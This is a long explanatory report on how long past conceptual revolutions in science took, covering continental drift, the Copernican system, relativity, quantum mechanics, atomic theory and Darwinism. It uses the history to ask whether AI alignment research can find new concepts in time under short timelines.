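# How long conceptual revolutions have taken, and what that implies for AI alignment on short timelines

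## What counts as a conceptual revolution, and when does the clock start and stop?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Some alignment researchers think existing ideas won't be enough for systems that capable, and that the field needs new basic concepts before it can state its problem properly. Others expect steady work with existing ideas to be enough. Many people in AI also have short timelines, meaning they expect AI that can do nearly all intellectual work to arrive within a few years.

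New basic concepts in science have usually taken decades to find and decades more to win acceptance. This history supports a gloomy argument that if alignment needs such concepts, and powerful AI is only years away, they will come too late unless something greatly speeds up the process.

The claim about history is harder to check than it looks because historians disagree about what a revolution is, and a single episode can last six years or sixty depending on which events one picks as its beginning and end.

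### Kuhn's sequence and its critics

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) supplied most of the vocabulary for discussing conceptual revolutions. Kuhn argued that a mature science is guided by a paradigm, meaning the theories, methods and model solutions that researchers in the field share. Most research is then "normal science", which he compared to solving puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that scientists doing normal science, like people doing a crossword, expect familiar methods to work and success to depend mostly on their own skill.

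Work of this kind eventually turns up an anomaly, an observation or contradiction that the accepted theory cannot explain. The philosopher Karl Popper held that one reproducible anomaly should be enough to reject a theory. Kuhn thought that scientists instead ignore anomalies or explain them away. An anomaly threatens the paradigm when it interferes with ordinary work, for instance by casting doubt on an instrument that everyone uses. If several such anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, which Kuhn called a crisis, and start to consider rival ideas. If the leading researchers abandon the old paradigm for one of these ideas, that is a revolution, and a new period of normal science follows.

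Kuhn also held that the old and new paradigms are "incommensurable", or lack a common measure. Weigert (2023), in *Relativity and Quantum Theory*, gives an example. For Newton, two events either happen at the same time or they do not, but for Einstein the answer depends on how the observer is moving, so "simultaneous" no longer means what it did.

The main objection is that much scientific change was gradual, and that people call it a revolution only in retrospect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) collects several versions of this objection. Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield, writing about Copernicus in 1961, said that thorough-going revolutions in science are "just about out of the question". Other historians looked closely at the supposed revolutionaries and found that each still worked partly within the old tradition. The start of the quantum revolution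 is also hard to date. In 1900 Max Planck derived the radiation formula that later became central to quantum theory, but he does not seem to have thought he was overthrowing anything, and Kuhn himself later moved the start of the revolution to 1905. By 1990 Kuhn was comparing revolutions to the formation of new species, which biologists recognise only afterwards and can never date exactly.

*Towards an Explanatory and Computational Theory of Scientific Discovery* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2009) reports critics' complaint that scientific change is often lengthy, whereas Kuhn's model suggests it is swift. Brad Wray, a philosopher of science, answered in 2011 that a revolution need not be abrupt, but must be thorough and made by a whole community. That seems right, and the objection weakens the argument about AI less than it first appears to, since slow change is consistent with the worry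 that new concepts arrive slowly. It does make the durations less precise, because a gradual change has a range of plausible start and end dates.

It makes sense to drop the contested parts of Kuhn's account and define a conceptual revolution as a change in the basic concepts a field uses to state its problems. The change can be gradual, and it can happen without anyone feeling that the field is in crisis.

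The definition excludes new results stated in the old concepts, however hard they were to get. Chemists in the late nineteenth century searched for elements to fill the gaps in the periodic table, and Kuhn remarks that success was "an occasion only for congratulations, not for surprise". The Higgs boson is another example. Hooper (2023) recalls in *What Makes A Discovery?* that physicists fully expected the Large Hadron Collider to find it, and most of them began to speak of a discovery almost as soon as the 2012 results came out. Difficulty also doesn't show that a problem lies outside normal science. Nobody yet knows how to combine quantum theory with general relativity, but Weigert classes this as an open problem within normal science, and not necessarily an anomaly, because no experiment contradicts either theory.

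The discovery of X-rays is a borderline case. Kuhn counted it as a paradigm change for the specialists concerned, because Lord Kelvin at first took X-rays for a hoax and laboratories had to shield their equipment and redo old work. But Kuhn also conceded that the discovery upset no theory in any obvious way for at least a decade, so it does not qualify under the plainer definition.

*Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues, 2026) scored US patents on impact, novelty and how far each made earlier work obsolete, then compared the scores with the inventions honoured in the National Inventor Hall of Fame. The lowest of an invention's three scores determined whether it looked paradigm-shifting, so great impact could not make up for middling novelty. Patents are a poor stand-in for scientific theories, but the result also suggests that fame alone is a bad way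 to choose cases.

### Start dates and end dates

Even a clear case is hard to date. Kuhn's favourite example was oxygen. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then thought burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier concluded by 1777 that it was a distinct gas, but he believed until he died that it contained a "principle of acidity" joined to caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810, and caloric lingered until the 1860s. The process took three years if it ended when Lavoisier recognised a new gas, and most of a century if it ended when chemists gave up caloric. Kuhn thought any exact date between 1774 and 1777 would be arbitrary.

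We can divide a conceptual revolution into three stages: from anomaly to idea, from idea to usable theory, and from usable theory to working consensus. A theory is usable when it is definite enough for other researchers to work out its consequences and check them. A field reaches working consensus when most of its active researchers use the new concepts in their own work.

The clock could start at any of three points. The earliest is the first anomaly, meaning the first observation that the old theory could not in fact explain. Starting there gives the longest durations, but nobody can identify the first anomaly at the time. For example, the DAMA experiment has reported a signal of 8.9 standard deviations that might come from dark matter, well above the 5 that particle physicists usually require. According to Hooper, very few physicists believe that dark matter is the cause. Historians will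 date a revolution from DAMA only if those physicists are wrong. The second possible start is when researchers recognise that the anomaly matters. The third, which is usually later still, is when someone first proposes the new idea.

The end of a revolution can also be dated to three points: when a usable theory exists, when the field reaches a working consensus, or when the theory enters textbooks. Textbooks are easy to date, but a theory normally enters them after the field has accepted it. Consensus is closer to what people mean when they say a revolution is over, though Hooper notes that there is no objective test for when a new paradigm has taken hold.

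In every case, the clock therefore starts when researchers in the field recognise the anomaly as a problem for the accepted theory, and stops at working consensus. This report also gives the dates of the idea and of the usable theory in between, so that readers can measure from or to those points instead, and it gives a range where the evidence supports only a range.

Starting the clock when researchers recognize a problem suits the comparison with alignment, because alignment researchers already know they have one. How many centuries an odd fact went unnoticed has little bearing on how long they will need. When to stop the clock is more debatable. An AI developer could act on a usable theory of alignment while most of the field still rejected it, so for some purposes the length of the first two stages matters more than the total.

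### Continental drift

Continental drift is a good case because the events are well documented and the length of the revolution depends heavily on when we start and stop the clock.

From the seventeenth century, mapmakers noticed that the edges of the continents fit together. Oreskes recounts in *Continental Drift* that fossil hunters in the nineteenth century found very similar plants and animals on lands that oceans now separate. This didn't trouble geologists much, because they had an explanation. They thought the Earth was cooling and shrinking, and the Austrian geologist Eduard Suess argued that parts of an ancient supercontinent had collapsed in the process and become ocean floor.

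That explanation failed early in the twentieth century. Mapping in the Alps and the Appalachians showed hundreds of miles of shortening in the rock layers, far more than cooling could produce. Physicists found that radioactive elements heat the Earth from within. Gravity measurements showed that mountains float on denser material below, so a continent could not sink and become sea floor. The old fossil evidence became an anomaly, because it implied that the continents had once been connected, but the land between them could not have sunk.

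Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved sideways, and set out the full case in a book in 1915. Geologists discussed the idea widely in the 1920s and mostly rejected it. Wegener pictured continents ploughing through the ocean floor, and critics objected that the forces he suggested were far too weak. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism, in which heat from radioactivity stirs slow currents in the Earth's mantle that carry the continents along like a conveyor belt. Many geologists read his work, but the opposition to Wegener's idea continued.

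Opposition to continental drift was strongest in the United States. Oreskes traces this to commitments that American geologists had made before the debate began. They prized a cautious method that weighed several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have picked one and then looked for support. They had also built very successful gravity calculations on a model of the crust that drift appeared to contradict. And they used the present to interpret the past, which is harder if the continents have moved. Also, few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the evidence lay, and NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* calls drift an answer to questions that nobody there was asking. In 1933 two American geologists explained the fossils with narrow land bridges that had risen and later sunk. The fossils were their only evidence for the bridges, but the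 idea caught on, and the debate subsided for about two decades.

In the 1950s, new instruments reopened the debate over continental drift. Lava weakly records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and physicists built magnetometers sensitive enough to read that record. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* describes how Keith Runcorn's group set out to show that the magnetic pole had wandered while the continents stayed put. Their European and North American rocks gave two different paths for the pole, and the difference vanished if the two continents had once been joined. This persuaded Runcorn that the continents had moved, but most geologists were not convinced, apparently because few of them knew enough about rock magnetism to judge the result.

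Meanwhile, echo-sounding had revealed a system of ridges about 60,000 kilometres long on the ocean floor. In 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that new sea floor forms at these ridges and spreads outward, carrying the continents with it. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews realized that this could be tested. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so spreading sea floor should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge. Lawrence Morley had the same idea at about the same time, but two journals rejected his paper. At a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in April 1966, Walter Pitman presented a magnetic profile across a Pacific ridge that showed this symmetry. That November, Lynn Sykes confirmed that faults between ridges move as sea-floor spreading predicts.

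After that, opinion changed quickly, though perhaps less quickly than the participants remembered. One historian dated the turn in American opinion to between the winter of 1966 and the following spring. But a report of 29 April 1967, reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*, still described geologists as split over whether the evidence amounted to proof. Researchers worked out the geometry of rigid plates moving on a sphere in 1967 and 1968. According to Oreskes, plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences by the early 1970s, so about 1970 is a fair date for working consensus.

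Whether this was a revolution in Kuhn's full sense is disputed. The philosopher Michael Ruse argued that geologists reasoned the same way before and after, and went on studying the same earthquakes and volcanoes. It was almost certainly a revolution on the plainer definition, because geologists went from asking how mountains rose on fixed continents to asking how plates form, collide and sink.

How long did it take? The table gives some of the defensible answers.

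| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Mapmakers notice the fit of the coasts, 17th century | Unifying theory, early 1970s | roughly 300 |
| Wegener's proposal, 1912 | Working consensus, about 1970 | 58 |
| Wide debate, 1920s | Acceptance, 1960s | about 40 |
| Hess's proposal, 1960 | Working consensus, about 1970 | 10 |
| Vine and Matthews's prediction, 1963 | Working consensus, about 1970 | 7 |
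| Pitman's profile, April 1966 | American opinion turns, spring 1967 | 1 |

The encyclopedia article *Plate Tectonic Theory and the Unification of the Earth Sciences* gives two durations in consecutive sentences: "nearly a century" for the idea that continents move, and "less than a decade" for plate tectonics.

By the dating rule, the whole process took between sixty and seventy years. Recognition of the anomaly came sometime in the decade or so before 1912, the idea in 1912, the usable theory in 1963 and consensus in about 1970. The first stage therefore took up to about ten years, the second fifty-one and the third about seven.

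The fifty-one-year figure needs care because it assumes that no usable theory existed before 1963. Oreskes would probably object. She says flatly that the usual explanation for the rejection of drift, the lack of a mechanism, is false, and points out that geologists now accept Holmes's currents as the cause of plate motion. If Holmes's version was already usable by about 1930, the second stage shrinks to about eighteen years, the third grows to forty, and most of the delay was the time it took to persuade people. The later date still seems better, because Holmes gave drift only a plausible cause, while Vine and Matthews gave it a test that it could clearly have failed and that it passed within three years of their paper.

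## How long did revolutions in physics take?

Most of the sixty-odd years of the continental drift story passed before geologists had a version of the idea they could test. The revolutions in physics don't follow that pattern or any other single one. Copernicus gave astronomers a complete theory of a moving Earth, but they took well over a century to accept that the Earth moves. German physicists accepted special relativity in about six years, but physicists had puzzled over the underlying problem for eighteen years before Einstein proposed it.

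### Sun-centred astronomy

The Copernican case, which is also cited in arguments about alignment, is the slowest of the five and has the most arbitrary start date. In the second century, Ptolemy put the Earth near the centre of the universe and had each planet move on a small circle whose centre travelled round a larger one. To match observations, he let the small circle's centre move uniformly only around an off-centre point, the equant. His predictions were good, but the equant violated Aristotle's physics, which astronomers were supposed to follow and which required truly uniform circular motion.

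The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolaus Copernicus* (2004) traces criticism of Ptolemy's model back to Ibn al-Haytham, who wrote about a thousand years ago that Ptolemy had assumed an arrangement "that cannot exist". In the thirteenth century, astronomers of the Maragha school built models without the equant. In Europe, Regiomontanus pointed out by 1463 that Ptolemy's Moon was sometimes twice as far away as at other times, so it should sometimes look twice as big. A fair start date for the revolution is 1463 if we begin with the astronomers Copernicus learned from. Starting with Ibn al-Haytham would add more than four centuries.

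Copernicus probably had his idea between 1508 and 1514. In 1514 a Cracow professor listed among his books a short manuscript whose author held that the Earth moves and the Sun stands still. Copernicus took another thirty years to develop the full theory, which he published in 1543. He spent nearly twenty of those years on observation and several more on computation, while also helping to run a cathedral chapter in a foggy town far from any university. His system fixed the order of the planets and the relative sizes of their orbits, which Ptolemy's left open, and it explained why planets sometimes appear to go backwards, but its predictions were hardly any more accurate. Erasmus Reinhold had computed new planetary tables from it by 1551, and the historian Owen Gingerich found them about as accurate as the old ones.

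Reinhold's tables show that the theory was usable in 1543, but Reinhold didn't believe that the Earth moves, and neither did most astronomers who worked with Copernicus's models. They admired Copernicus for getting rid of the equant. Tredwell and Barker (2004), in *Copernicus' First Friends*, found probably no more than a dozen people before 1610 who thought the Sun-centred system was physically real. Some of them argued that Copernicus explained why a planet's backward motion always goes with a particular position of the Sun, which Ptolemy only described. The comet of 1577 persuaded Michael Maestlin, because its path would have taken it through Ptolemy's solid spheres but fitted into the gap that Copernicus left between Venus and the Earth.

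Those who doubted Copernicus had a serious alternative in Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. It gives exactly the same relative positions as Copernicus's system, so when Galileo saw through his telescope in 1610 that Venus has phases like the Moon's, he had evidence against Ptolemy's system but not against Tycho's. Only observations of the stars could distinguish Tycho's system from Copernicus's. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called parallax, but nobody could detect it.

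Copernicans answered that the stars were too far away for parallax to be visible. But observers of the time thought they saw stars as small discs, and a star that looked like a disc from so far away would have to be enormous. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011) describes how the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli made this argument in 1651. *The Accuracy of Galileo's Observations and the Early Search for Stellar Parallax* argues that Galileo's own measurements of stars, taken at face value, counted against the theory he was defending. The discs were spurious, but nobody knew that yet, so at least some of the delay came from reasonable doubt. According to *Visible Stars as Apparent Observational Evidence in Favor of the Copernican Principle* (2009), Robert Hooke still thought in the 1670s that only parallax could decide the matter.

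Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits, published from 1609, greatly improved predictions but did not end the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* reports that by 1680 Isaac Newton knew seven about equally accurate methods of calculating planetary orbits, only two of which used Kepler's rule that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. In November 1684 Newton sent Edmond Halley nine pages showing that a force that weakens with the square of the distance produces an elliptical orbit. Soon afterwards he worked out that the planetary system's centre of gravity always lies in or very near the Sun, which gave a physical reason to prefer Copernicus's system to Tycho's. He expanded the nine pages into the five-hundred-page *Principia*, published in 1687.

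Newton's theory let astronomers calculate things that none of them could before. A planet's mass is proportional to r³/T², where r is the radius of a moon's orbit and T is the time the orbit takes, so they could work out the mass of any planet with a moon. *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (Nauenberg 2015) describes how Newton used this method to compare the masses of Jupiter and Saturn with the Sun's. Newton also calculated that the Earth's rotation makes it bulge by 17 miles at the equator, compared with the true figure of 13 miles.

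A reasonable guess is that astronomers had given up the stationary Earth by about 1700. *How Facts & Problems Evolve when Natural Philosophies Change* (2020), from the history website Descartes Agonistes, puts the wide acceptance of Copernicus before Newton was 25, so by about 1667. Gingerich thought that Newton's theory persuaded astronomers, and noted that there was no celebration when Friedrich Bessel measured parallax in 1838. The 1667 date may be right for educated opinion, but it looks too early for working astronomers, given Hooke's doubts and the fact that Giovanni Domenico Cassini, the leading observer of the later seventeenth century, sided with Tycho. In 1728 James Bradley found the first direct evidence that the Earth moves, a yearly change in the apparent positions of stars caused by the Earth's speed, but few astronomers can still have needed it.

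On these dates, the third stage took about 160 years, far longer than the other two. If the theory became usable only when Newton supplied the physics, most of that time belongs in the second stage.

Scientists were also slow to accept Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers on the Continent disliked a force that acted across empty space, and Newton could not explain how it did so. A French expedition that set out for Lapland in 1736 confirmed the flattening of the Earth that the theory predicted, but the theory still gave only half the observed rate for one slow change in the Moon's orbit. Mathematicians did not resolve that discrepancy until around 1750. By the 1790s, a century after the *Principia*, researchers on orbits and on the shape of the Earth had accepted the theory.

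### Special relativity

Physicists in the nineteenth century thought that light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so there should have been an ether wind. Experimenters looked for its effect on the bending of light in glass and found none. Darrigol (2005) explains in *The Genesis of the Theory of Relativity* that this didn't worry them much, because Augustin Fresnel had suggested that moving glass or water partly drags the ether along, which would hide the effect. In 1850 Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed the drag by sending light through running water.

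Albert Michelson designed a far more sensitive test. He split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles and compared their arrival times. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed u, the round trip along the direction of motion should take longer by a factor of 1/(1 − u²/c²), where c is the speed of light, and the round trip across it by only 1/√(1 − u²/c²). The two times should differ by about five parts in a billion. When Michelson first ran the experiment in 1881, he overlooked the second factor and so expected twice the difference that the theory predicted, an error Alfred Potier pointed out to him. He repeated the experiment in 1887 with Edward Morley and better equipment, and again found no difference. In 1886 the two had confirmed Fresnel's drag with much greater precision than before. Both experiments were good, but no theory of the ether could reconcile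 their results, so we time the revolution from 1887.

Hendrik Lorentz saved the ether theory by supposing that moving bodies shrink slightly in the direction of motion. He also used a modified "local time", t − vx/c² for a body moving at speed v, as a mathematical aid. *Minkowski's Modern World* (Walter 2010) describes how Henri Poincaré recognized in 1900 that two moving observers would get local time if they set their clocks by exchanging light signals and ignored their own motion. But Poincaré still held that clocks at rest in the ether kept the true time. In 1905 Albert Einstein called the ether superfluous and treated every steadily moving observer's time as equally good, so physicists had to give up the concept of a single time for everybody.

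Historians still argue about how much of this Poincaré already had. *Convergences and Divergences* (2025) disagrees with a recent book by Jean-Marc Ginoux, which credits Poincaré with the main mathematical structures before June 1905. The answer depends largely on whether a theory is defined by its equations or its concepts. The dispute matters little here because it changes the date of the idea by at most five years.

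Special relativity at first did little to improve predictions that physicists could test. Walter Kaufmann, who was measuring fast electrons in Bonn, noted in 1906 that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories gave the same equations of motion for the electron, and his results seemed to contradict both. Einstein also made a new prediction that a clock carried around a closed path at speed v for a time t would come back slow by ½t(v/c)², but nobody could then measure so small a lag.

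Few physicists took up special relativity at first. Max Born recalled that in 1905 some people said they knew the ether's properties better than those of matter, according to *Max Born, Albert Einstein and Hermann Minkowski's Space-Time Formalism of Special Relativity* (2012). Walter counts nine people who published on relativity in 1906 and twenty-three in 1907. When a journal asked Einstein for a review article in 1907, he knew of only five papers by other people. In September 1908 Hermann Minkowski gave a lecture recasting the theory as the geometry of a four-dimensional world, and interest then grew quickly. Arnold Sommerfeld taught what he believed was the first university course on relativity that winter, according to the Einstein Papers Project.

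Walter (2011), in *Henri Poincaré, theoretical physics, and relativity theory in Paris*, found 662 articles on relativity published between 1905 and 1916, about half of them in German journals and only seven percent by French authors. German theorists seem to have reached a working consensus around 1911, with France some way behind. Lorentz's electron theory probably helped them move quickly, because it had already made much of the mathematics familiar. *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025) shows that leading physicists in both countries were absorbing the theory by early 1905.

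The first stage, from 1887 to 1905, was the longest. The second took almost no time, because Einstein's first paper on the subject already contained a usable theory.

### General relativity

In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers attributed the difference to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, rather than to a flaw in the theory. This was sensible, because Le Verrier had correctly predicted Neptune from similar irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Dating the start of the revolution to 1859 would therefore include nearly fifty years in which few people thought they needed a new theory of gravity.

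Einstein developed general relativity to resolve a clash between two theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. We therefore count from some point between 1905 and 1907, when most physicists were still ignoring special relativity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a paper on whether AI could have made the same discovery, describes Einstein's route. In 1907 he realised that acceleration mimics gravity. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity bends light and slows clocks, and that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn.

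Einstein and Grossmann nearly completed general relativity in 1913. They wrote down an expression very close to the correct one, then rejected it because they wrongly believed it failed to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. This mistake accounted for two of the eight years the theory took. In November 1915 Einstein returned to his earlier approach and submitted four papers in four weeks, the last of which contained the final equations.

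General relativity required physicists to give up the idea of gravity as a force acting across a fixed, flat space, but it let them calculate Mercury's motion accurately. Each time Mercury goes around the Sun, its orbit turns by an extra 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians, where G is Newton's constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. This adds up to the missing 43 seconds of arc per century, and the formula contains no number that Einstein could have adjusted to fit. The theory also predicted that the Sun bends passing starlight twice as much as a Newtonian calculation suggests, and Arthur Eddington's eclipse expedition confirmed this in 1919.

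It is hard to say when this revolution ended. The few specialists in gravitation were using Einstein's concepts by about 1920, but very little happened from the mid-1920s until the 1950s. Most physicists had no use for general relativity, though they did not reject it, because its effects in the solar system are tiny and quantum mechanics offered far more to do. The subject revived in the 1960s, when astronomers discovered quasars and pulsars, which they could not understand without the theory. The third stage lasted about five years if the "field" means the specialists, or about fifty if it means everyone who now uses the theory.

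### Quantum mechanics

Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff showed that the light inside a closed, evenly heated cavity depends only on the temperature, not on what the walls are made of. He challenged physicists to find the formula for this dependence. For forty years, physicists expected existing physics to solve this puzzle, known as the black-body problem.

In 1900 new measurements in Berlin of the light inside a heated cavity disagreed with the best formula available. Max Planck found a formula that fitted, then derived it by assuming that the vibrating charges in the cavity walls hold energy only in units of hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. Classical physics gives every possible vibration of the light the same average energy, and since the frequencies have no upper limit, the total energy is infinite. Under Planck's assumption, a high-frequency vibration needs a large unit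 of energy, which heat rarely supplies, so the total is finite.

Unusually, the idea came before most physicists recognised the anomaly. Kuhn prefers to date the start to 1905, when Einstein argued that light itself comes in discrete units of energy. In 1907 Einstein used the same idea to explain why solids absorb less heat at low temperatures than they should. According to the Einstein Papers Project, measurements by Walther Nernst and others from around 1910 confirmed this explanation. In 1911 leading physicists met in Brussels to discuss the problem. Any date from 1900 to 1911 could serve as the start, and the table below uses 1900.

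Fifteen years of partial success followed. Classical physics implied that atoms should collapse, since their positive and negative parts attract each other. In 1913 Niels Bohr avoided this problem by allowing electrons only certain orbits, and he calculated the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. The same method failed for helium, the next simplest atom. In the spring of 1925 Wolfgang Pauli told a friend that physics was so muddled that he wished he had become a film comedian.

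Within about two months, Werner Heisenberg had dropped the orbits and built a theory from quantities that experimenters can measure, such as the frequencies and brightness of emitted light. Max Born and Pascual Jordan helped him turn it into a full mathematical scheme, and Paul Dirac developed his own version in Cambridge. Erwin Schrödinger published his wave equation in early 1926 and soon showed that it was equivalent to Heisenberg's theory. Born interpreted the waves as probabilities that summer, and in 1927 Heisenberg stated the uncertainty relation, which limits how exactly a particle can have both a position and a momentum. The theory took about two years to reach its final form, and perhaps a dozen people did most of the work.

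Physicists gave up the concept of a particle's path. Weigert describes how Heisenberg reconsidered the tracks that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which droplets form where a particle passes. The tracks look like paths, but the droplets are far bigger than an electron, so they don't show that it had an exact position and speed at each moment. Quantum mechanics, which did without paths, let physicists analyse the helium atom, and by 1927 they could calculate why two hydrogen atoms bind into a molecule.

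Physicists accepted quantum mechanics quickly: most atomic physicists were using it by 1930, when nearly all its early critics were still alive. Its acceptance therefore doesn't fit Planck's later remark that new theories win because their opponents die out. But the physicists using it didn't agree on what it meant, and Weigert notes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of what happens when someone measures a quantum system.

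Nearly all the time therefore went into the second stage, the 25 years between Planck's units of energy and a theory that worked for atoms in general. Counting from Kirchhoff would add 40 years before that stage.

### The reality of atoms

By about 1800 chemists knew that substances combine in fixed proportions by weight, which is strange if matter is continuous and can mix in any ratio. Between 1803 and 1808 John Dalton proposed that each element consists of identical atoms with a characteristic weight. But he had no way to tell how many atoms of each kind a compound contained. He assumed that water had one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom, which halved the atomic weight he calculated for oxygen.

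Amedeo Avogadro suggested a solution in 1811, that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, but chemists mostly ignored it. They kept using conflicting sets of atomic weights until Stanislao Cannizzaro revived Avogadro's idea and argued for it at a congress in Karlsruhe in 1860. Atomic theory became usable for chemistry as a whole at about that time. The second stage had lasted over fifty years, although Avogadro's solution had been in print for almost all of them.

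Chemists then used the idea of atoms constantly, but some prominent scientists, among them Ernst Mach and Wilhelm Ostwald, regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. Most minds were changed by a calculation that could not be made if matter were continuous. In 1905 Einstein worked out how far a speck floating in water should wander as molecules strike it. The average of the squared distance in any one direction is RTt/(3πηaN), where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, t the time, η the viscosity of the water, a the radius of the speck and N the number of molecules in a standard quantity of matter. Everything except N can be measured, so N can be calculated by watching specks through a microscope. Jean Perrin did this in 1908 and 1909 and got a number close to those from different methods, and Ostwald accepted that atoms were real.

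The third stage therefore lasted about fifty years, roughly as long as the second. It was much shorter for chemists alone, since most of them were using the idea of atoms in their work well before 1900, whatever they thought atoms really were.

### Slow preparation and fast finishes

Four of the cases included a burst of very fast work. Newton expanded nine pages into the *Principia* in under three years. Einstein produced special relativity in one paper and corrected general relativity in a month. Quantum mechanics took its final form in about two years.

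Each of these bursts followed years of earlier work, so their length is not the time it takes to find a new concept. Darrigol calls it a myth that Einstein found relativity in a single stroke of genius. Nauenberg recounts that Newton had compared the Moon's fall towards the Earth with gravity at the surface by 1669, some sixteen years before he started the book. Heisenberg and Schrödinger had a quarter of a century of failed and half-successful quantum theories to learn from. The bursts do show that a field can be much closer to the end of a revolution than it feels to the people in it, as Pauli's complaint suggests.

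The table uses the dating rule throughout. Many of the dates are approximate, and the consensus dates are the least certain.

| Case | Problem recognised | Idea | Usable theory | Working consensus | Years in each stage | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving Earth | 1463 | 1508–1514 | 1543 | about 1700 (1667 to 1728) | 50, 30, **160** | about 240 |
| Special relativity | 1887 | 1905 | 1905 | about 1911 | **18**, 0, 6 | about 24 |
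| General relativity, specialists only | 1905–1907 | 1907 | 1915 | about 1920 | up to 2, **8**, 5 | about 15 |
| General relativity, wider use | 1905–1907 | 1907 | 1915 | 1960s | up to 2, 8, **50** | about 60 |
| Quantum mechanics | 1900 (posed about 1860) | 1900 | 1925–1927 | about 1930 | 0, **26**, 4 | about 30 |
| Reality of atoms | about 1800 | 1803–1808 | about 1860 | about 1909 | 5, **55**, 50 | about 110 |

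## How long did revolutions in biology and medicine take?

Astronomers calculated with Copernicus's system for well over a century before Newton supplied the physics that explained it. Charles Darwin's theory of evolution had a similar gap, because Darwin could not explain how parents pass traits to their offspring. Biologists took about seventy years to fill it. Two later discoveries, that genes are made of DNA and that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, were much faster, taking about fifteen years each.

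### Common descent

Darwin made two claims in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). The first, common descent, was that living species are the modified descendants of shared ancestors. The second, natural selection, was meant to explain the modification. Individuals vary, more are born than can survive, and those with helpful variations leave more offspring, so these variations build up over generations. Darwin himself distinguished between the two claims. *The Reception of Darwinism in the Nineteenth Century* (Larson 2009) quotes an 1863 letter in which he called natural selection "utterly unimportant" compared with the question of whether species had been created or modified.

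Naturalists accepted common descent quickly. Hardly any American naturalist publicly supported evolution before 1859, but by the mid-1870s nearly all the naturalists in the National Academy of Sciences had accepted it or died. British scientists moved at about the same pace, and the French were slower. Even in Britain, the first years were difficult. Charles Finney Cox recalled in a 1909 address, reprinted in *From the Annals Archive* (2009), that for a full decade Darwin had to plead with scientific acquaintances to agree with him even a little.

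No single experiment persuaded them. In 1861 quarry workers in Bavaria found a headless fossil of *Archaeopteryx*, which had feathers and several reptilian features. Darwin's ally Thomas Henry Huxley guessed that it had had teeth, and a second specimen, found in 1877, had a head with teeth. The American palaeontologist Othniel Marsh assembled a series of fossil horses that ran from small animals with four or five toes to the modern horse with one. Huxley and his friends also helped the idea of common descent spread by placing supporters in university posts and scientific societies. The idea gave young biologists a great deal to do, since they could now try to work out how all groups of animals were related. However, later statistical work found no clear split by age between those who accepted the idea and those who resisted it.

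By the 1830s geologists knew that old species had vanished and new ones had appeared, but they couldn't explain well where the new ones came from, so we can start counting there. Darwin was convinced of common descent by 1837. He then waited twenty-two years to publish, and spent eight of them classifying barnacles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution*, he feared the contempt that specialists had shown for *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, a popular book on evolution published anonymously in 1844. He hurried into print only after June 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an outline of nearly the same theory. At least some of the second stage was therefore due to Darwin's caution, and he might have shortened it by ten years or more if he had been bolder.

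### Natural selection and the missing theory of inheritance

Natural selection did much worse. It lost ground from the 1860s onwards, and by 1900 biologists were talking about its demise. Even Huxley left it out of his 1880 lecture celebrating the *Origin*'s 21st anniversary. Bowler (2009), in *Evolution, Society, and Culture, 1875-1925*, points out that the whole evolutionary movement was called Darwinism even though few scientists accepted Darwin's explanation of how evolution worked.

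Their main difficulty was inheritance. Darwin at first assumed that offspring are a blend of their parents. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued in 1867 that blending would swamp any new variation. Suppose an animal differs from the average by d, and it and its descendants all mate with average partners. Its offspring differ from the average by d/2, the next generation by d/4, and the nth by d/2ⁿ. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of the original difference remains, so selection has almost no variation to act on.

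Darwin answered in 1868 with his theory of pangenesis, in which every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive cells. Few biologists believed it, and his cousin Francis Galton found no evidence for it in experiments on rabbits. In the 1880s August Weismann proposed that the chromosomes, rod-like bodies in the cell nucleus, carry hereditary material that an animal's life cannot alter. He cut the tails off generations of mice, and their young still grew tails of normal length. Weismann's idea was closer to the truth than Darwin's, but it was very speculative and had only a small following.

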